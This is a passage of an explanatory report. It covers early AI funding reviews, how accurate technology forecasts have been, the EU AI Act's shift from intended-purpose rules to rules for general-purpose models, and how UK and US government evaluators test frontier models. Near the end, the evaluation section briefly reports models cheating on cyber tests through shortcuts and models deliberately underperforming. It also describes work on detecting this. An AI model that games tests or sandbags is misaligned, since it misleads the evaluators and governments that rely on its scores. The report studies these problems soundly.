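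The agency's speech programme met its target, but the agency declined to pay for a follow-on programme. In 1971 it had asked for a system that could understand sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. In 1976 Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, did so with 1,011 words and understood about 95% of the sentences correctly. Lighthill had expected only tiny vocabularies to be feasible, and was proved wrong within four years. However, Harpy relied on strict limits on which words could follow which, and that fits his view that programs needed specialised knowledge.

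### The Fifth Generation and Alvey

British funding returned because of a Japanese plan. In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry appointed a committee to decide what kind of computer should come next. After about two years, the committee proposed machines that would reason by logic, using many processors at once. The machines were also supposed to understand speech and to translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, leaving people to do only 10% of the translating. This plan became the Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982.

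Britain responded within months. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national research programme, and the government announced it in April 1983. The Alvey programme was to cost £350 million over five years, with the government paying £200 million and industry the rest. One of its main subjects was "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name that avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and suited Lighthill's preference for specialised knowledge. The lean period in Britain had lasted about ten years.

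The Japanese planners overestimated the need for their machines, whereas Darwin had underestimated the need for computers. The project spent more than $400 million in ten years. Its engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers were improving so fast that customers had little reason to buy special ones. Faster logical reasoning also didn't give the machines the everyday knowledge that conversation and translation require. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

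The planners were right that computers would one day translate and understand speech, but they erred in betting on one method, logic programming. That field included the kind of work that had survived at Edinburgh. Alain Colmerauer, a co-inventor of Prolog, had earlier worked on machine translation in Montreal, where he developed the notation that METEO's programmers used. Research that two sceptical reviews had discouraged therefore contributed to METEO, which was a modest success, and to the planners' project, which was an expensive disappointment.

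Officials have several reasons to overrate a technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists some from American weapons programmes, including underestimating how long a plan will take and competition between the armed services. Programme managers may also exaggerate to win money. The Fifth Generation was a civilian project in another country, so these findings don't explain it directly, but a ministry that wants to lead an industry has similar temptations.

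### Whether Lighthill was wrong

Lighthill's main prediction was that AI would split up within 25 years, by 1997. The prediction held up fairly well over that period. Researchers on vision, speech and language had mostly gone separate ways, with their own conferences and methods. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining a very fast search with a hand-tuned method of scoring positions, much like the approach Lighthill had described in the chess programs of 1972.

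The field later reunited as the same kinds of neural network proved useful for images, speech and language. A single model can now translate a letter, write software and prove a theorem. This is much closer to the general-purpose program that Lighthill had called as remote as ever, and it supports the critics who thought that AI had general methods worth studying for their own sake. But the most successful methods learn from enormous amounts of data, and hardly anyone on either side in 1973 expected that to be the answer.

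How accurate ALPAC's forecast was also depends on the period considered. The committee was right that nobody could predict when machines would translate well, but it was too pessimistic about how soon rough translations would be useful, even to its own sponsors.

### How famous errors mislead

A reader who knows that machine translation eventually worked will tend to think this was foreseeable in 1966, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked everyone to rate how likely each possible ending had been. People who had been given an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A fair assessment of ALPAC therefore has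 to rely on what the committee could have learned in 1966.

Even someone who avoids this bias can be misled by the choice of cases. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 proposals, of which 100 would succeed. They approve 70 of those 100 and reject 30. Of the 900 that would fail, they approve 90 and reject 810.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 90 |
| Rejected | 30 | 810 |

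Only 30 of the 840 rejections (3.6%) are mistakes, but a historian who starts from successful technologies will find all 30 and none of the 810 correct rejections. Rosenberg admits that his discussion is anecdotal. The discussion is good evidence that experts can fail to foresee a technology's uses, but it can't show how often this happens. He also warns readers against feeling superior to people who missed what now looks obvious.

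A reviewer with a low error rate can still have a bad record if the errors are expensive enough. If each success would have been worth $1 billion and each failure would have wasted $10 million, the 30 mistaken rejections lose $30 billion and the 810 correct ones save only $8.1 billion. Someone who collects famous errors may therefore be right about the cost of excessive caution but greatly exaggerate how often reviewers are wrong.

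Correct rejections are easy to forget because the rejected projects leave little behind. In 1969 a committee under the physicist Richard Garwin reviewed the American plan for a supersonic airliner. It mainly considered whether the aircraft would make commercial sense and how noisy it would be, and it recommended that the government withdraw its support. President Nixon went ahead anyway, but Congress ended the funding in 1971. The British and French continued with Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Only two airlines bought it, and they flew 14 aircraft between them. The committee had judged a single use, which was all its task required, and its scepticism proved sound.

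### How often technology forecasts come true

A better way to estimate the error rate is to collect old forecasts without knowing how they turned out, and then score them all. Several studies have tried this. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel to judge 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared different methods and periods. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, 128 of them about technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result.

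| Study | Technology forecasts | What counted as correct | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Part of a sample of 300 | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Part of the same sample | The same | 14% |
| Mullins, 10 years or more ahead | 128 | The same | 37% |
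| Kott and Perconti, about 20 to 30 years ahead | 81 | The technology was ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, it had to appear between about 2013 and 2027 for the forecast to count as correct. If the weapon was ready in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would score it as a complete success because they asked only whether the weapon existed by 2020.

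The choice of documents matters too. Mullins used the same 30% rule and, unlike the earlier study, found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten. A NASA study of space was right in 19 of 28 cases, while a 1964 survey of experts was right in about 10 of 61. Computing has been easier to forecast than most subjects. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct. By 1967 people could see that computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, a trend Darwin could not yet see in 1946.

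Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same. These studies don't support the idea that forecasters are usually too pessimistic. They may even make forecasters look more cautious than they are, because the average timing error leaves out predictions of technologies that never appeared. Those predictions were too optimistic, but there is no actual date to compare them with.

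However, all of these researchers scored only predictions that somebody had made. A reviewer who overlooks a use makes no forecast about it, so these studies could not count the mistake. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as making a false prediction. Their result also deserves some caution because both worked for the US Army Research Laboratory and all ten of their assessors were civilian employees of the Army, which has an interest in military forecasts being useful.

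Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that it was hard to learn much from the results. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, and they rarely state how confident the forecaster was. Without that, a 50% success rate is hard to judge, because it would be excellent for someone who claimed to be 50% sure but poor for someone who claimed 90%. The researchers also had no good measure of how difficult the forecasts were, and a forecaster can be right nearly every time by making only easy predictions, such as that computers will get faster, which don't tell a government what it needs to know.

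## How the EU first classified AI by intended purpose

Nobody revised Darwin's estimate that one computer might serve all of Britain, but the European Union revised its first assessment of AI, mostly within three years. Its successive drafts are a good record of what was wrong with that assessment.

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act and published an impact assessment explaining why the Commission thought a law was necessary and comparing several forms it might take. Under the proposal, an AI system's risk category depended mainly on its intended purpose. This works for software made to do one job, but it gave the Commission no good way to classify a model that can do hundreds of jobs.

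### How the Commission assessed risk

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) calls AI "an emerging general-purpose technology" and gives examples from farming to the search for vaccines. But the Commission assessed its risks one use at a time. It started with 132 uses from a draft international technical report, added others from Parliament and a public consultation, and judged them by ten criteria. These included how many people a system could affect, how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible, and whether existing law already dealt with it.

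Two of the criteria were how widely people used a system or were about to use it, and whether it had already caused harm or serious concern. The Commission admitted that good evidence of harm was scarce. Its method therefore tended to pick out uses that already existed or already worried people, much as Darwin had considered the calculations scientists were already doing.

The resulting list covered eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The Commission could later add uses within those areas, but covering a danger in any other area would have required a new law.

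The Commission considered making each company assess its own system against general criteria instead. It acknowledged that this might catch dangerous uses missing from its list, but rejected the idea because it would raise companies' costs and leave them unsure whether the law applied to them. It also decided against regulating whole sectors, because a program that files documents for a court is low-risk even though courts are a sensitive place to use AI. These reasons for preferring a list of specific uses were sensible as long as each system had a specific use.

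Neither the impact assessment nor the proposal offered a way to classify a system that had no single purpose. The impact assessment's method started from a system's "intended use", and the proposal's articles had no separate rule for systems without one. The proposal came closest in a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own, which asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" and other components to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used them.

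This was an omission even at the time, because OpenAI had been offering its general language model GPT-3 to selected developers since June 2020. But the Commission noted that most AI systems in use still followed hand-written rules, which helps to explain why it thought of AI as a collection of separate products.

### One model, two uses

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) placed most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever developed a system, or had it developed, to sell or use under its own name. The intended purpose was the use that the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If that use was on the list of high-risk uses, the provider had to manage the system's risks, document how it worked, make human oversight possible and check that it met the law's requirements before selling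 it.

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells it as an assistant for drafting business letters. Drafting letters is not on the list, so the company has almost no duties. A year later, an employer pastes 400 applications for one job into the assistant and asks for the best 20. Screening job applications is on the list, but it is hard to identify anyone who has the resulting duties.

The company is the provider, but it mentions only letters in its documents. The proposal required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that were already high-risk, so the company could ignore even an obvious second use.

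The employer was only a user, and users' duties also applied only to high-risk systems. Under Article 28, a user who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system became its provider, but this rule did not apply because the assistant was not high-risk when the employer changed its purpose. A regulator might have argued that the employer had put a new high-risk system into service under its own name. That argument would have been strained, since the employer had only typed a request, and the more natural reading is that nobody was responsible.

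If a software firm had built a screening product on the same model and sold it to employers, that firm would clearly have been the provider. But it would have been responsible for a model it had not trained and could not inspect, and only the recital would have supported a request for information.

The company that trained the model could also have accurately described it as suitable for almost any task involving text. The proposal did not make clear whether a model described this way would be high-risk. If it counted as high-risk for every listed use, the company would have had to prepare it for marking exams and assessing loans, even if no customer wanted it for either. But if it did not count as high-risk for any of them, companies would have had a good reason to describe their products vaguely.

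Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, cite the proposal's heavy reliance on intended purpose as one of its shortcomings. The concept comes from product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. It suits products such as lifts and toys, whose makers know how people will use them. Belgium raised the problem of responsibility early, asking in comments to the Council of the EU (2021) whether the user, the developer or the supplier would have to reduce a risk, and whether a contract could shift the whole burden to the user.

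### How the Council and Parliament changed the proposal

The Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected Parliament must both approve most EU laws. Slovenia chaired the Council in late 2021 and produced the first revision, the *Presidency compromise text* (2021). It defined general-purpose systems by functions such as answering questions, recognising speech and translating. It stated that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties. Anyone who used such a system for a particular purpose would become the provider.

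This settled who was responsible, but it put the whole burden on the party that knew least about the model. In the example, the employer would have had to meet all the requirements for a high-risk system, while the company that trained the model would only have been expected to cooperate.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the policy in May. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes new articles that imposed some of the high-risk duties on providers of any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use. The Council kept this approach in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. This exemption would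 have brought back part of the original problem, because the provider's description of its product would again have helped determine its duties.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, when millions of people were using ChatGPT. It proposed separate rules for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever purpose they declared for the model. But the rules would have applied to small models as well as the most powerful ones.

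In autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for foundation models. Negotiators had still not settled the issue in December, when the Council of the EU (2023) listed it among the topics for the last round of political negotiations. They agreed on a compromise that month, and the AI Act became law in 2024.

| Text | Duties of the company that trained the model | Who answers when an employer uses it to screen applicants |
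|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Almost none, if it sells the model for drafting letters | Probably nobody |
| Council draft, November 2021 | None, beyond cooperation | The employer |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk duties, unless it excludes high-risk uses in good faith | The employer |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for every foundation model | The employer, if the change counts as a substantial modification |
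| Final act, 2024 | Documentation for every general-purpose model, and more for the most capable | The employer |

### Why the final act kept the list of uses

The final act closed the gap in Article 28. Anyone who makes an existing system high-risk by changing its purpose, even a general-purpose system, is now its provider. The act also added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own products. Providers of these models must document them, give the companies that build on them the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it last updated in October 2026, says the act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

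There is a good case for keeping the list. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) argued that focusing on a system's actual purpose would attach duties to real risks and spare trivial uses. The association had an interest in lighter rules, but its argument is sound for harms that depend on the setting. In hiring, for example, the employer, unlike the company that trained the model, knows which applicants it rejected, can check whether it rejected too many women, and can have a person review the results. American regulators had similar reasons for judging genetically engineered products by their use.

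But the list still depends on people noticing that a new use is on it. A firm that sells a screening product will probably take legal advice, whereas a manager who asks a writing assistant to rank some applicants may not know that this makes the employer a provider, and a regulator will find such use hard to detect.

Like the American product rules, the list does little about deliberate misuse, such as using a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. It makes more sense to address those dangers by starting with what the model can do.

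### The computing threshold

The act imposes further duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU and can spread widely through the products built on them. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

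The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is about 430,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017 needed. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens needs

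*C* ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴

This is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, *C* is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies, although users would probably not notice a difference between the two models.

Any threshold would produce such cases, so this is a minor objection. A more serious one is that the amount of computing used in training measures what went into a model, and its relation to what the model can do keeps changing. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer before responding, which doesn't count as training. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds to work well.

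The threshold also becomes outdated, because the act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That standard rises every year, while 10²⁵ stays the same until someone changes it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold. A model trained only on biological data, using far less computing, might help someone design a harmful organism, and it might not be general enough to fall under this chapter.

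In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited role for such thresholds, as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. A company can estimate how much computation training will require before it begins, and regulators can check the figure without agreeing on how to measure danger.

The act mostly uses the number this way. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the group. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking into account test results, the kinds of data the model handles and the number of users. It can also change the threshold. These powers make a crude measure acceptable, as long as the Commission uses them.

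The amount of computing used to modify a model also helps determine who is responsible for the changes. Under Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A firm that adjusts a large model to screen applicants would normally use much less. It would still be the provider of a high-risk screening system, but the original company would remain responsible for the model.

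### How the Code of Practice identifies systemic risks

Independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain how companies could meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter covers models with systemic risk and has two ways of identifying the risks. One is a fixed list of four that every signatory must assess:

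- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The other is an open search, in which the provider lists further risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's many examples include major accidents, discrimination, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The provider must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then decides which risks are systemic under the act and describes scenarios in which each might occur.

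This is an improvement on the 2021 method, which allowed new uses to be added only within eight areas. It resembles the advice of the American biosecurity committee of 2006, which wanted officials to look beyond a list of known microbes. It also brings back something like the alternative the Commission rejected in 2021, in which companies would have assessed their own systems against general criteria. The largest developers can afford such assessments more easily than the small firms the Commission was worried about.

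The quality of the open search depends on the provider's judgement, and a provider has a commercial reason to keep its list of risks short. In the hiring example, the provider would have to consider discrimination. But simple keyword filters can discriminate too, so it could plausibly conclude that the risk does not come specifically from advanced capabilities and leave it off the list. The employer's own duties would then be applicants' main protection under the act.

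### Delays and amendments by late 2026

Those duties do not apply yet. On 8 July 2026 Parliament and the Council signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the listed uses, including hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

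The amendment did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. It added two prohibited practices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The chapter on these models, which was missing from the 2021 proposal, therefore took effect well before the list of uses that was central to that proposal.

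One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. In 2021 the Commission assumed that many would be ready within three to four years. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It recommends the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

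Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. But the delay does leave job applicants with less protection in the meantime. An employer who uses a letter-writing assistant to rank them in December 2026 must still obey discrimination and data protection laws, but will have no high-risk duties under the AI Act for another year.

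## How government AI evaluators choose what to test

While the EU was working out how to classify AI models, Britain and the United States set up public bodies to test them. These bodies rely mainly on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, often in one field such as cyber security or biology. A model has hundreds of uses, so the evaluators have to choose a few to test, and their choice affects what governments believe about the model as a whole.

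### The evaluators in late 2026

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year.

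The new mandate removed some questions, chiefly about bias, but the institute still studies a wide range of subjects. Since the change, AISI has published work on how voters use chatbots, how models persuade people, whether they flatter users and how much they help people with common work tasks, along with many cyber tests.

The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, surveyed early computer projects in 1946. The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although the news site FedScoop thought its main role was much the same. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Trump's order to call AI "super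 intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American models with those of adversaries, looks for hidden behaviour in foreign models and represents American interests against foreign regulation.

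Requiring a risk to be "demonstrable" makes sense for a small office that has to justify its work, but it favours risks that somebody has already thought of, because those are the easiest to demonstrate. The European Commission's 2021 criteria had the same weakness, since they favoured harms that had already happened or already worried people.

The EU AI Office is a regulator and has legal powers that the British and American evaluators lack. It can test a general-purpose model itself if the provider's documents don't show whether the model complies with the AI Act, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The British and American evaluators depend on developers' cooperation, except when testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

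The national bodies also work together in a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network has since dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common testing practices.

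### Why the list of fields is short

Government evaluators keep the list short mainly because they put the most severe harms first. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the fields AISI tests as critical to national security and public safety. One dangerous use is enough to make a technology dangerous, so it makes sense to start with the uses that could kill the most people or disrupt the most services.

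Expertise is also scarce. Evaluators need biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The US centre therefore consults the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

Money is the third constraint, especially in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The US centre had also lost two directors since April and had no permanent replacement. The British centre has to economise too, and has released a tool that stops a test once its result is precise enough.

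Evaluators probably also choose tests for convenience. A computer can check whether attack software works, so they can run thousands of cyber tests safely and cheaply, which they can't do with toxins. In the 1960s, Daddario expected assessments to emphasise effects that experts could measure with confidence, and the large number of published cyber tests fits that expectation.

Sponsors can narrow the list further. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

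This is a reasonable test for the order's main purpose of protecting computer systems from attack. But the label "covered frontier model" sounds like a judgement of the whole model. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave unusual help with biological weapons would not qualify, so an official who used the label as a general sign of danger would overlook it.

A sponsor can also cause an evaluator to drop a topic. In August 2026, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). The administration had requested such findings in its AI Action Plan. The centre had covered censorship in September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, but its July 2026 report on another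 Chinese model has no section on it. Readers of the later report can't tell whether the model was free of censorship or the centre had left the subject out.

The centre's independence is in doubt for other reasons. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a news report that three senior officials would move to the White House. The Associated Press, in the article ABC ran, also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems slightly too strong, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and the centre published draft guidance on testing in late November.

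### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

A capability evaluation begins with a harm that officials fear. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, that harm was cyberattack. Within a week of the release, the British and American evaluators published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They chose two sets of tasks to represent that harm. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for partial progress. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps.

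| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of "overall cyber capability". For other models, they calculated this score from many tasks in several areas of cyber security. Because of how Kimi K3 was being run, they could give it only some of the tests, and its overall score came from ExploitBench alone, which covers one component of one browser. They disclosed this and drew a wider margin of error around the score.

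A wider margin of error accounts for the small number of tasks but not for their similarity. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of flaws in V8, a model that failed on all of them could still succeed on up to about 7% of the rest. That limit doesn't apply to attacks on email systems or phones, which may require different skills. Executive Gov, a news site, reports that NIST's statisticians make a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across similar questions, and note that the two may differ. Neither figure measures accuracy on other kinds of questions.

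Skills in one field can also create dangers in another. In October 2026 AISI described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool provides less protection than expected. An evaluator who only asked biology questions would miss this risk.

### How hard the evaluators try

Evaluators then have to get the best performance they can from the model, a process called elicitation. This includes giving the model instructions, software tools and computing time. A model that fails after poor elicitation may still be capable of the task.

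Small choices in how a test is run can change the scores. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators used the developer's recommended instruction for mathematics questions, which only told the model to lay out its answer as an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also varied, from 21.4% in that report to 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a difference nearly three times the first result's stated standard error.

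Computing time, which evaluators measure in tokens, probably matters more. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens.

Within that limit, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best models did so in six or seven. An average of 17 steps makes Kimi K3 look as if it usually gets halfway, which is true but is not what a defender most needs to know. If its real success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success:

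1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do the task. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate closely, so the real rate could be well above or below 10%. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that their network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route for the attacker.

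A model's score can also misrepresent its abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it hasn't used, although finding the shortcut may itself be a worrying skill. A model may also do badly on purpose, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

### Comparison with people

A score means little to a minister without some comparison with people, so evaluators often express a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI and CAISI estimated that the simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

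The 20-hour figure gives readers a sense of scale, but they may take it to mean that the model can do any 20-hour job. The figure applies to a prepared network with no defenders. When AISI writes about trends, it is careful to call the tests behind its estimates of cyber task length a "narrow cyber suite".

Human comparisons are getting harder to make because models can do much longer tasks. In March 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, but only half the time. It found that the task length models could manage at that success rate had been doubling about every seven months. AISI has since reported that task length in its cyber tests was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased.

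If an evaluator paid three experts to each attempt 100 tasks as long as the 20-hour network attack, the work would take 6,000 hours, or at least three years full-time for one person. An evaluator with a budget of $10 million a year will be tempted to use fewer or shorter tasks, or to estimate how long people would take. Results also go out of date quickly. If task lengths double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a government that relies on last year's tests has a poor idea of what current models can do.

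For misuse, officials want to know how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it, which evaluators call uplift. How long an expert would take is therefore not quite the right comparison. Evaluators can measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without access to the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft guide to such studies by February 2027, so common American practice is still being worked out.

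### How many results become one score

The US centre, CAISI, has the clearest published method for combining results from several fields. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in five fields (CAISI, 2026). The table compares the model with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
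|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
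| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five fields | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The centre borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

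*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds on any task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

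DeepSeek's results fit poorly with the method's assumption that one number describes a model's ability at everything. DeepSeek was well behind Opus 4.6 in cyber security and abstract reasoning but slightly ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks. Several of the mathematics scores are close to 100%, so those tests can no longer separate the best models, and the harder tests largely determine the ranking.

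The choice of fields also affects the gap. The centre weights each field equally, so one hacking benchmark counted as much for DeepSeek as three mathematics benchmarks together. The centre had estimated that hacking score from only some of the tasks. By simple averages, which are cruder than the centre's method, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 7.7 percentage points across all five fields and by 5.3 points without abstract reasoning. In science and mathematics alone, DeepSeek leads by 1.6 points.

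Two months later, the centre's report on GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, so the phrase "overall capabilities" now covered four fields instead of five: cyber security, software, science and mathematics. There may have been a good practical reason for the change.

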